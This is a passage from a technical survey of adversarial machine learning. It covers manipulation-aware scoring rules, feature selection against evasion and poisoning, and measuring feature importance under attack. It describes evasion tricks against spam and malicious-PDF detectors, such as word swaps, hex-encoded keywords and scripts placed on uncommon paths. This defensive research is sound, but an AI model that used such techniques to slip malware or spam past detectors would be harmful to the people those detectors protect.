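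The experiment is unusual in testing such weights on people with a real incentive to manipulate them, but its income comparison rests on only 91 and 74 weekly observations. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with, and the changes in behaviour among people who saw the income rule were too noisy to distinguish from zero. Across the three outcomes, the cost-aware rules also had a 5% lower error when participants could not see them, so part of their advantage may come from smaller weights, which reduce overfitting, rather than from anticipating manipulation.

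The experiment also gives an estimate of how much transparency increases error. Revealing the lasso rules raised their error by 23%. Replacing hidden lasso rules with visible cost-aware ones raised it by only 8%, which may be acceptable where the law requires a lender to explain its decisions. These estimates come from the April 2020 version of the paper. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) are later revisions, so the final figures may differ.

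### Worst case or equilibrium?

A budget is a crude way to model how hard features are to fake, since changes carry no penalty up to a limit and are impossible beyond it. An equilibrium model replaces the limit with a gradual penalty and an estimate of what the attacker gains. This can change which attack the defender expects. In an example with two attributes, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found a worst-case error of 11.1% when they ignored the penalty, compared with an equilibrium error of 5.6%. The worst attack multiplied the second attribute by 3.8, but the most profitable one multiplied the first by 7 and shrank the second to 0.3 of its value, so a defender who prepared for the worst case would have prepared for the wrong attack.

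A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as the limits on how much each feature can change are right. An equilibrium forecast can fail if the attacker is irrational, values success more than expected or finds an easier method. A worst-case model with realistic limits for each feature seems safer for malware and spam, where the attacker's aims directly oppose the defender's. An equilibrium model is usually more sensible for loans and welfare payments, because the worst case includes applicants who deliberately hurt their own chances.

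Equilibrium models also differ in who moves first. In the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the operator adjusts the classifier after seeing the manipulated data. In the Kenyan experiment, the designer set the rule first and kept to it. Frankel and Kartik explain in *Improving Information* why keeping to a rule can be hard. A rule that puts less weight on the data discourages manipulation, which makes the data more informative and tempts the designer to increase the weight again. A government agency may be able to resist this temptation, but competing lenders probably can't, since each would gain by using the better data.

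### Estimating the costs

Paying people to change their behaviour gives the most direct estimate, but it is expensive and captures only the tricks people already know. The researchers in Kenya therefore used focus groups to find the most effective ways to manipulate each behaviour, and discussed such methods with participants beforehand.

Asking people to estimate the costs is cheaper than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from academics to online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a 0.75 correlation with the measured costs but were too low overall. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud specialists and set the cost of making every possible change at 100. On that scale, faking a location costs 4, changing the amount costs up to 26, and switching to a different stolen card costs 49. Melo and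 colleagues describe these values as illustrative.

An operator can also compare old data with new. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest treating spam from the mid-1990s as unmanipulated and measuring how much later spam differs from it. Operators can make some features harder to fake. A lender, for example, can verify home ownership, and can use the model to predict whether doing so would be worthwhile.

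A decision-maker will not know every method of manipulation. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a decision-maker who knows only some of the available actions and their costs, and who judges each rule by its worst result over all the actions people might take. The paper proves that for every non-linear rule, some linear rule does at least as well in the worst case. Finding the best linear rule is computationally intractable in general.

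Rough estimates can still be useful. In the simulation with three behaviours, doubling the assumed costs and ignoring the interactions between behaviours raised the cost-aware rule's error from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the 3,961 of ordinary least squares. The running example shows how an operator might hedge when they don't know whether attackers can move the strong feature by 1.2 or not at all.

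| Budget assumed in training | Accuracy if the strong feature cannot move | Accuracy if it can move by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 88.0% | 82.7% |
| 1.2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Training with an intermediate budget of 0.8 is never the best choice, but it is at most 4.1 points below the best one. Training as if the feature were safe can lose 12.7 points, and training as if it were fully exposed can lose 8.0.

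## Choosing features when the test data will be attacked

An operator who trains with the wrong budget can correct the weights at the next retraining. Discarding a feature is harder to undo, because the operator usually stops collecting it. Discarding features still has benefits, since a smaller classifier runs faster, is easier to read and is less likely to fit noise. But analysts often choose features by the weights learned from clean data, which can leave out features that would have made an attack difficult.

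### Selecting by weight

The simplest way to choose k features is to train a classifier once and keep the k features with the largest absolute weights. In recursive elimination, the analyst trains a classifier, removes the feature with the smallest absolute weight, retrains on the rest and repeats until k features remain. With the lasso, the analyst raises the penalty on absolute weights until only k weights are nonzero.

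In practice, the lasso may need a cutoff too. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used software that left tiny weights where there should have been zeros, so they removed every feature whose weight was below 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the dataset.

The methods can select different features when some features are copies of one another. One version of the running example has eight copies of the strong feature, each with a weight of 0.25, and 25 weak features with weights of 0.4. Ranking these 33 features by weight and keeping the top 25 discards all eight copies, and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.1%. Recursive elimination keeps some of the copies because it retrains after each removal, which shifts the removed copy's weight to the others. Once only four copies are left, each has a weight of 0.5 and outranks the weak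 features. A classifier that uses the final 25 features has an accuracy of about 91%. The lasso would also keep at least one copy, because its penalty depends only on the copies' total weight.

### When fewer features help the attacker

In the original running example, all three methods keep the strong feature and then fill the remaining places with weak ones. The table gives the results of standard training on only the selected features.

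| Features kept | Clean accuracy | Every feature may move by 0.3 | Total change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong only) | 84.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 86.3% | 70.8% | 57.2% |
| 11 | 88.2% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| 26 | 92.1% | 55.6% | 76.0% |

Keeping six features instead of 26 lowers accuracy on clean data by 5.8 points. The smaller set is 15.2 points more accurate if the attacker can change every feature slightly, but 18.8 points less accurate if the attacker's total change is limited, because fewer weak features are left to outweigh the strong one.

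Spammers who can rewrite only a few words can also replace a word that the filter counts with one it doesn't, an option the running example leaves out.

### Swapping a selected word for an unselected one

Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), call it feature cross-substitution when an attacker replaces one feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance", and readers will still understand the message. The same method works outside email. Unix has several commands that display a text file, so a detector trained to look for one of them will miss a malicious script that uses another.

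Suppose a filter flags any message with a score above 2, and gives "money" a weight of 1.5, "cash" 1.2 and "prize" 1.0. A message with "money" and "prize" scores 2.5. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the score falls to 2.2 and the filter still flags the message. If the analyst had dropped "cash" to save space and the other weights had stayed the same, the altered message would score only 1.0 and get through. Yet dropping "cash" might have barely reduced the filter's accuracy on clean data.

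Ordinary measures of distance underestimate this attack because they count the swap as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik put interchangeable words into an equivalence class. Under their measure, deleting "money" adds one unit of distance, but replacing it with another member of its class adds none. The attacker looks for the message closest to the original that passes the classifier, with a limited number of test messages and a limit on the total distance. If no version within that distance passes, the attacker sends the original.

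Li and Vorobeychik tested how feature selection affects evasion by keeping the n features whose frequency differed most between the two classes and training four kinds of classifier on them, including a linear SVM. They used two email collections and a set of internet advertisements. On the larger email collection, from Enron, they varied n from 5 to 1,000.

On unaltered data, the error typically stopped falling after a certain number of features, and an analyst would normally stop adding them there. Under attack, it took more features to reach the lowest error. Features that look redundant on unaltered data can still help, because they leave the attacker fewer substitute words that the classifier doesn't count. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error, and larger equivalence classes made the problem worse.

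### Grouping interchangeable features

A simple defence is to use each equivalence class as a single feature. For yes-or-no features, the new feature is 1 if any member is present, and for word counts it can be the total over all members. In the example above, a feature for "money or cash" with a weight of 1.5 would leave the score at 2.5 after the swap.

On the Enron data, this heuristic often did better than two existing methods designed for adversarial classification. It did relatively poorly on the other email collection, Ling-spam, although an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there. Grouping discards information, which may explain the poor result. In the spelling attacks, words that differed by up to two letters counted as equivalent, so unrelated words such as "cash" and "case" were also merged.

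Detectors of malicious PDF files provide another test of grouping. A PDF contains objects arranged in a tree, and a detector called SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree are present in a file. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same or similar meaning, partly to make evasion harder, and has 961 features. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues attacked both detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real malicious PDFs and checks that the files still do harm. SL2013 withstood the attack for 16% of the test files and Hidost for only 2%. Merging paths protects against swaps within a group, but EvadeML could also make other changes.

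### Letting the attacker influence the selection

Li and Vorobeychik's more general method chooses the weights and the features together, while taking into account how each attacker will respond. With legitimate messages labelled −1 and spam +1, it minimises

α·Σ_legit max(0, 1 + w·x_j) + (1 − α)·Σ_spam max(0, 1 − w·F(x_j; w)) + λ‖w‖₁.

F(x_j; w) is the message that spammer j would send in response to the weights w, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The last term is the lasso's penalty, which removes features. Dropping a feature lowers the penalty but may make evasion easier for some spammers, which raises the second term. The program removes the feature only if the penalty falls by more than the second term rises.

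This is harder to solve than robust training because the spammer's response can jump. A tiny change in one weight may make a completely different message the cheapest one that passes. Li and Vorobeychik therefore write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record the message each spammer chooses. A complete version would need constraints for every message that a spammer could possibly send, so they use two shortcuts:

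- They group the spam into about 100 clusters and treat the average of each cluster as one attacker.
- They begin with a few random attacks and solve for the weights. They then compute each attacker's best response to those weights, add it to the list and solve again, until no new attacks appear.

On all three datasets, the program had a lower error under attack than an ordinary SVM, the grouping heuristic and the two existing adversarial methods. It kept more features as the simulated attackers gained more test messages.

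The comparison favours the integer program, since the tests used the same kind of attacker that it was trained against. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) report further experiments in which their approach also copes when its model of the attacker is wrong. They also propose a simpler alternative that repeatedly adds successful attacks to the training data and retrains. Old attacks stay in the data, unlike in the procedure that made the weights in the running example jump back and forth. This alternative performed nearly as well as the integer program, handled much larger problems and works with any classifier.

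### Adding the effort of evasion to accuracy

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared sets of attributes by their error at equilibrium, which requires an estimate of the attacker's profits. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, need only a way to count changes. For each set of features θ, they estimate the classifier's accuracy on clean data, G(θ), and the average smallest change that gets a malicious example past it, S(θ). They then look for the set of m features that maximises

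G(θ) + λ·S(θ).

Checking every set would take too long, so they build one up a feature at a time.

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each remaining feature in turn to the current set and train a classifier on the result.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, and simulate attacks to find how many changes evasion requires.
4. Divide each evasion effort by the largest one found in this round, multiply by λ and add the accuracy.
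5. Keep the feature with the highest total, and return to step 2 until the set has m features.

A backward version starts with all the features and removes one per round. Without the evasion term, both versions are standard wrapper methods, which evaluate features by retraining a classifier on different subsets.

Suppose that in one round, adding the word "offer" gives an accuracy of 95.0% and forces a spammer to change four words, while adding "invoice" gives 94.5% and forces six changes. With λ = 0.5, "offer" scores 0.950 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 1.28 and "invoice" scores 0.945 + 0.5 = 1.45. Ordinary selection would add "offer", but this method adds "invoice". The evasion term has a large influence at this setting, since a candidate that requires 10% less effort from the attacker than the hardest one to evade must be five percentage points more accurate to be chosen.

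For spam, Zhang and colleagues used a linear SVM and a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They first reduced more than 20,000 words to 500 with an ordinary selection method, then ran the forward version on training sets of 2,500 emails. They chose λ from three values, allowing the share of unaltered spam caught to fall by at most 1%. They compared their method with ordinary forward selection, using 100 to 400 selected words.

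The difference between the two methods on unaltered mail was not statistically significant. Under attack, the new method always caught significantly more spam, whether the attacker knew the classifier exactly or had to practise on a substitute trained on 500 emails. But even with a substitute, an attacker who knew which words the new method's filter used could evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them.

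The PDF experiment used counts of 114 keywords and a non-linear SVM. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. The backward version again did better than ordinary elimination on average, but the results varied a lot between runs. When the attacker knew the detector exactly, few differences were significant. When the attacker had a substitute for the detector, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker could add only about three.

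The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malware than in legitimate files. This makes sense because an attacker who can only add keywords cannot remove these. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method needing less computation could apply this rule directly by preferring keywords that are rare in legitimate files. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest removing only features that indicate benign behaviour.

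A method that needs less computation would be valuable, because choosing 400 of 500 words with the full method means evaluating about 120,000 candidate sets, each with five rounds of training and testing and a simulated attack. Measuring how evenly a classifier spreads its weight would avoid the simulation, but in a test on 200 linear classifiers, this measure had almost no correlation with the effort needed to evade them. It does not account for how far the malicious examples are from the decision boundary.

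### Features the attacker cannot remove

Both methods described so far treat selected features as roughly equally hard to change. Tong and colleagues look for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. In a PDF, one example is the entry that makes a script run when someone opens the file.

Tong and colleagues find conserved features by experiment. They delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and run the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors for malicious behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, the corresponding feature may be conserved. They then replace the object with one from a benign file and test again, and keep the feature only if this also stops the attack. Results can differ between files, so they drop a feature if the number of files whose attack works without it is at least three times the number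 whose attack fails.

They also trained a linear SVM with an ℓ1 penalty and adjusted the penalty until it kept as many features as there were conserved ones. They did this for SL2013, Hidost and a yes-or-no version of PDFRate, a detector based on a file's content and metadata.

| Detector's features | Total | Conserved | Conserved features in a sparse selection of the same size | Features kept before all conserved ones are included |
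|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate (yes-or-no) | 135 | 4 | 1 | 83 |

Sparse selection does much better than chance on SL2013, since eight features picked at random would almost never include three of the conserved ones, but it still misses most of them. Some features predict malware only because attackers are careless. For example, attackers may leave a file's author blank, which they can fix in seconds. Conversely, a script may depend on the PDF's page list, but benign files have page lists too, so this feature alone does little to separate the classes.

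The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the attacker can move the strong feature and 20 of the 25 weak ones by 0.3, but cannot change the other five. All the weak features have the same label strength and weight, so no method based on weights can identify the five safe ones. A classifier that uses the strong feature and five exposed weak ones is 86.3% accurate on clean data and 70.8% accurate under attack. Replacing those five with the safe ones raises accuracy under attack to 79.4% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

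Keeping only the conserved features is not a good solution either. A classifier trained on SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on every test file, while one trained on eight features from sparse selection did poorly. But with a false positive rate of 4%, the conserved-feature classifier missed 11% of ordinary malware files, far too many for practical use.

Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and specifying during training which ones the attacker could not change. They repeatedly attacked the detector, added the altered examples to its training data and retrained it.

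| Training | SL2013: attacks withstood | Hidost: attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained, any feature may change | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Both detectors are non-linear SVMs, so these figures don't show what would happen to the weights of a linear one. For a linear classifier, the equivalent step is to give each conserved feature a budget of zero, so that the penalty in robust training doesn't apply to its weight.

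Whether a feature is conserved also depends on how the detector reads the file. One attack encoded keywords such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal, which the implementation of PDFRate failed to decode. The malware still worked, but its conserved features seemed to be missing, and a classifier that used only those features detected none of the altered files. The version retrained on all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still detected 98%. Another attack placed its script on paths so uncommon that SL2013 and Hidost ignore them. This is also feature cross-substitution, but with an unselected path instead of an unselected word.

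### Does selection raise or lower the cost of an attack?

Bao and colleagues concluded that feature selection makes linear classifiers more secure, which appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues and Li and Vorobeychik. They trained logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, ransomware from harmless software, and malicious from benign PDFs. They varied the penalty to get classifiers with different numbers of features, then searched for the smallest change that would cause an error.

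The raw measurements are mixed. With all 784 pixels, the smallest total change that fooled the digit classifier was about three times as large as with ten pixels. The smallest Euclidean change was lower for the ten-pixel classifier and roughly the same for all the others. Selection made attacks clearly harder only when the attacker could change every pixel.

Bao and colleagues argue that these raw distances are unfair to small classifiers, because changing three features out of ten is a bigger distortion than changing three out of 784. They divide the distance by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features kept and p is 1, 2 or ∞ for the three budgets. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the result is the change as a fraction of the largest possible change. After this correction, attacks on smaller classifiers require a larger change under all three budgets.

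The running example has the same pattern. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that moves an input to the boundary is the input's margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. For an input with the average margin, the table compares using all 26 features, with their standard weights, to using the strong feature alone.

| Limit on the adversary | Raw distance, 26 features | Raw distance, 1 feature | Normalised, 26 features | Normalised, 1 feature |
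|---|---|---|---|---|
| total change (ℓ1) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Selection halves the total change that the attacker needs, but it reduces the number of features by a factor of 26, so the change per feature is 13 times as large. The ℓ∞ row needs no correction because this budget already applies to each feature separately. Its increase is a gain in security against an attacker who can change every feature slightly.

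For the other budgets, the right measure depends on what takes the attacker effort. A spammer who has to disguise three words does the same work whether the filter counts ten words or ten thousand, so the raw distance is the better measure. Normalising can even make two classifiers look different when they are equally hard to attack. Adding 26 features with negligible weights to the running example would halve the normalised ℓ1 distance without making any attack easier.

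The normalised distance is more relevant if the operator also checks for unusual inputs, since a large change to a few features might stand out. Bao and colleagues tested this by measuring the statistical difference between attacked and clean examples. The difference grew as they removed features, and they conclude that attacks on small classifiers are easier to detect. However, the difference between two sets of clean examples grew at about the same rate, so the ratio of the two differences stayed roughly constant. A detector has to distinguish attacks from ordinary variation, so this is weak evidence that detection gets easier.

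The criticism of raw distances also does not undermine Zhang and colleagues' main result. They compared two ways of choosing the same number of features, so normalising would divide both distances by the same amount.

Bao and colleagues show that discarding most features can reduce accuracy only slightly. Keeping ten of the 114 PDF keywords reduced it by only about 0.3%, and keeping ten pixels reduced it by about 4.5%. They expect the discarded features to be of little use to an attacker, which may be true of pixels near the edge of an image. This is less convincing for words, since a word can be redundant as a predictor because it carries the same information as another.

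### A recent method: Adversarial LassoNet

Researchers have since combined feature selection with adversarial training in neural networks. The existing method LassoNet adds a linear classifier to a neural network and penalises the linear weights. The network may use a feature only if the feature's linear weight is not zero, so setting that weight to zero removes the feature from the whole model. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains this model on a mixture of clean and altered examples. It makes each altered example by moving a clean one a fixed Euclidean distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

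The method aims to select stable features that don't depend on spurious correlations, rather than to stop a deliberate attacker. On ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, it improved accuracy on data from a changed distribution by 4.4% and the repeatability of the selected features by 6.3%. On a lung-cancer screening dataset with 1,264 measurements per sample, it raised test accuracy by 5.3%. But only about 17 of that dataset's 87 samples are for testing, so the gain is roughly one more correct prediction.

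Huang and colleagues assume that some spurious features are sensitive to small changes in the input. This is plausible for weak accidental patterns, but a spurious feature can also be strong, like the one with a label strength of 0.8 that robust training kept in the running example. In a linear classifier on the running example's data, the choice of a Euclidean change would not alter the order in which the penalty removes features, because the best weights stay proportional to the label strengths. Any benefit would have to come from correlations between features or from the non-linear part of the model. An operator who expects a particular attack would probably do better to train on that attack.

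### When the attacker corrupts the selection itself

All of these methods assume clean training data, but an attacker who can add training examples can interfere with the selection. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) added carefully designed files to a set of 300 PDFs. When these made up less than 5% of the data, about 15 files, the lasso's choice of features was almost random compared with its choice on clean data. At 20%, its classification error had risen from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression was somewhat less affected, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) shows that an attacker who can alter the existing data can also make the lasso pick or drop particular features. Newer methods offer some protection. In *Provable Guarantees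 For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2026) combine an ℓ1 penalty with trimming, which leaves out the training examples that fit worst. They prove that this recovers the true set of features in linear and logistic regression even if an adversary arbitrarily corrupts a constant fraction of the examples, and that the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The "true" features here are those that determine the label in uncorrupted data, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes those features at test time.

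## Measuring importance on attacked data

Before relying on a ranking of features, an operator can test it by simulating an attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) set out a general procedure for this, which they call security evaluation, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*.

### Accuracy as the attack grows

The operator first writes down assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The goal might be to get as much spam as possible past a filter, or to get one particular message through. The assumptions about knowledge cover what the attacker knows of the training data, the list of features, the type of classifier, its weights and any feedback it gives. Those about abilities include which examples and features the attacker can change, by how much, and which features can only change together. For a rational attacker, these assumptions determine the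 best attack. The operator applies that attack to the test data at increasing strength and plots the classifier's performance.

In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues compared linear SVMs with logistic regression, each using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. The attacker knew the weights and went through the words in order of absolute weight, inserting missing words with negative weights and disguising words with positive weights.

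On unaltered mail, the eight classifiers performed almost equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did best throughout. Once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words, none of the eight caught any spam.

A curve over attack strengths is more informative than a test at one strength because which of two classifiers performs better can depend on the strength. In the running example, the standard classifier starts to perform worse than the strong feature alone at a per-feature budget of about 0.13.

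The same procedure can compare features if the attacker fakes one at a time. Biggio and colleagues did this for a system that checks a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. This rose to about 10% when impostors had a perfect copy of the face and about 70% when they had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The system combined the two scores with a non-linear rule, and real copies are rarely perfect, but the test shows that the fingerprint needs more protection than the face.

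The simulated changes must also be possible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) lists common constraints on tabular data, such as features that must stay fixed, valid ranges and dependencies between features. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) score robustness from 0 to 100 with a tool that discounts attacks producing implausible records. They used it to test a tree-based network intrusion detector that was right on 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records.

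| Attacks used | Score averaged over attacks | Score against the most effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions, mostly designed for images | 83 | 73 |

The average of 65 does not show a serious weakness. One attack reduced accuracy to 11.3%, while another raised the average by changing no predictions. The scores in the bottom row are high only because the attacks were unsuitable. One of them put values as large as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1, so the tool gave that attack's successes almost no weight. Even the adapted attacks may overstate what an attacker could do, since the tool checks that a record has exactly one network protocol but not that the intrusion would still work after switching protocols.

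### Removing a feature and attacking again

A common way to measure importance on clean data is to remove a feature, retrain and see how much accuracy falls. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a version of this to compare rankings. It replaces the top-ranked features with their training averages in both the training and test data, retrains the model from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly as more features are replaced.

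Measuring importance under attack takes two more steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the features.
2. Find the worst attack on it within the budget, and measure accuracy under that attack.
3. Remove a feature, or a group of features, and retrain from scratch.
4. Find the worst attack on the new classifier within the same budget, and measure accuracy again.

The fall in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the importance of what was removed. Here are the accuracies for the running example.

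| Adversary and training | All 26 features | Without the strong feature | Without the 25 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, standard training | 92.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Every feature may move by 0.3, standard training | 55.6% | 30.9% | 75.8% |
| Every feature may move by 0.3, robust training | 75.8% | 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Total change of 2, standard training | 50.0% | 72.6% | 15.9% |
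| Total change of 2, robust training | 78.4% | 72.6% | 50.0% |

On clean data, the strong feature and the group of weak ones are equally important, since removing either lowers the score by 8.0 points. Under the per-feature attack, the importance of the weak features is −20.2 points with standard training and zero with robust training. A feature may therefore have negative importance because the training method gave it too much weight, so a negative value doesn't always mean that the operator should discard it.

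Step 4 needs a new attack because the adversary will adapt to the new classifier. With a total budget of 2, the original attack moves only the strong feature. If the operator removed that feature and reused the attack, the remaining features would be unchanged and accuracy would appear to be 84.1%. An adversary who attacks the weak features instead would reduce accuracy to 72.6%.

Redundant features can also affect accuracy under attack even when they don't affect clean accuracy. If the data contain eight copies of the strong feature and the attacker has to alter each copy separately, removing seven of them doesn't change clean accuracy. But under a total attack budget of 2, removing them lowers the accuracy of standard training from 87.1% to 50.0%, because the weight that was spread over eight columns is now on one. Removing a single copy would have made no difference, so an operator should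 test groups of related features as well as individual ones.

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes a "mitigation score" for feature selection. The score is the accuracy lost to an attack before selection minus the accuracy lost after selection. For an SVM on a cyberattack dataset with more than 260 features, the score was positive for all four reduction methods under every attack tested.

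The mitigation score can mislead because it ignores how accurate the classifier was before the attack. In the running example, with standard training and a per-feature budget of 0.3, keeping only the strong feature scores 28.2 points. A classifier that always predicted the same class would score 36.5, since an attack could not lower its accuracy. The test-time attack in the study was also weak because it added the same number to every feature, and the effects of such a change partly cancel in a linear classifier with both positive and negative weights.

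### Why shuffling understates an attack

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, without retraining the classifier. Meymani and Razavi-Far note that it can be unreliable when features are highly correlated. Another problem, specific to attacks, is that a shuffled value is as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose an analyst shuffles each of the 25 weak features separately. Each value changes by more than 1 on average, and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 75.8%. An adversary who moves the same features by only 0.3, always in the harmful direction, reduces accuracy to 63.8%. The adversary's smaller changes do more damage because they turn the weak features into evidence for the wrong class, while shuffling only removes the information in them.

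Shuffling can also exaggerate the risk of manipulation because it treats a feature that nobody can alter the same as one that anyone can fake. A bank that shuffled a verified repayment record would learn how much the model relies on it, but not the risk that someone will manipulate it.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure the importance of a set of features without removing or shuffling them. They hold all other features fixed and look for the smallest change to the set that alters the prediction. The smaller the change, the more important the set. This avoids the need for a reference value to stand for a missing feature, since the choice of value can bias the result. If black stands for "missing" in a photograph, for example, a black dog seems unimportant because blacking it out barely changes the image.

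For neural networks, finding the smallest change exactly is intractable, so Hsieh and colleagues use an attack to find an upper bound on it. For a linear classifier, the smallest change is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights in the set. The table gives the result for an example whose margin is 4.0, the average in the running example.

| How the change is measured | Changing only the strong feature | Changing only the 25 weak features |
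|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The weak features matter more under the first measure, and the strong feature matters more under the last. These distances show which features leave a given classifier exposed, but finding out how well it would do without them requires retraining.

### Integrated gradients for a linear model

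Analysts often want to explain a single decision rather than rank features over a whole dataset. Integrated gradients is a popular method for dividing a prediction among the features. It compares the input x with a baseline input u, such as an all-black image or an average applicant. For each feature, it averages the model's sensitivity to that feature along the straight line from u to x and multiplies the average by the feature's change, x_i − u_i.

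If the output F depends only on the score w·x, the sensitivity to feature i is always w_i times a factor that all features share. Chalasani and colleagues use this to derive a closed form. Each feature's attribution is F(x) − F(u) multiplied by its share,

w_i(x_i − u_i) / (w·(x − u)).

With weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a baseline of zero, the features of the earlier input (2, −0.5) contribute 1.6 and −0.3 to its score of 1.3, or 123% and −23% of it. A logistic model turns this score into a probability of 0.786, which is 0.286 above the baseline probability of 0.5. Splitting this difference in the same proportions gives attributions of 0.352 and −0.066.

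The shares depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), they become 160% and −60%. They can also become very large when the input and the baseline have nearly the same score, and they are undefined when the scores are equal. The contributions to the score, w_i(x_i − u_i), don't have these problems with equal or nearly equal scores because they aren't divided by the difference in scores.

### Stable attributions and robust training

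An explanation is hard to trust if a tiny change to the input alters it completely. Chalasani and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty for unstable attributions to standard training. They prove that, for linear models with a convex loss that never increases with the margin, standard training with one version of this penalty has exactly the same objective as robust training under an ℓ∞ budget.

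Their penalty is based on attributions of the loss rather than the prediction. For each altered version of a training example within the budget, integrated gradients divides the change in loss among the features. The penalty for that example is the largest sum of absolute attributions across these altered versions.

Let δ_i be the change to feature i. The total of the absolute attributions is the average slope of the loss between the original and attacked inputs, multiplied by Σ|w_i·δ_i|. This second factor is largest when every feature moves by the full ε. The slope is largest when the margin falls as far as possible, because a convex loss gets steeper as the margin falls. The worst attack maximizes both. All its attributions have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to the full rise in loss, which is the loss under attack minus the original loss.

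With the same weights and ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the margin from 1.3 to 0.6, which raises the logistic loss from 0.241 to 0.437. The penalty is this increase of 0.196. The two features contribute 0.112 and 0.084 to it.

Explaining the loss can produce different weights from explaining the score. If the analyst explains the score, an attack changes feature i's attribution by w_i·δ_i, and the largest possible total change is ε·Σ|w_i| for every input. Adding that total to the loss gives the ordinary ℓ1 penalty instead of robust training. Chalasani and colleagues chose to explain the loss because both it and the model's output depend only on the score.

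The theorem links stable explanations to one kind of robustness, but a stable explanation may still depend on a feature that is easy to fake. In the running example, robust training with ε = 0.3 leaves only the strong feature, and no change within the budget can shift its contribution to the score by more than 0.42. If that feature recorded whether applicants say they own a home, and applicants could move it by 1.2, the classifier would be right only 42.1% of the time. The weak features it discarded would be right 84.1% of the time if nobody could alter them. Perfect stability is also easy to achieve, since a classifier with all its weights at zero has attributions that never change.

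### How explanations move under attack

Earlier research on unstable explanations often considered an attacker who tries to mislead the analyst by altering the data used for the explanation. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack on partial dependence plots. Such a plot shows the model's average prediction when one feature is set to each of a series of values and the others are left as they are in the data.

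Baniecki and colleagues prove that altering the data can move any point on the plot by at most 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, where B is the largest absolute prediction. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In their experiments with neural networks, a search for harmful changes could usually distort the plots drastically on a diabetes dataset but had much less success on a synthetic one. Conditional dependence plots, which average only over examples with similar values of the feature, were less robust on average.

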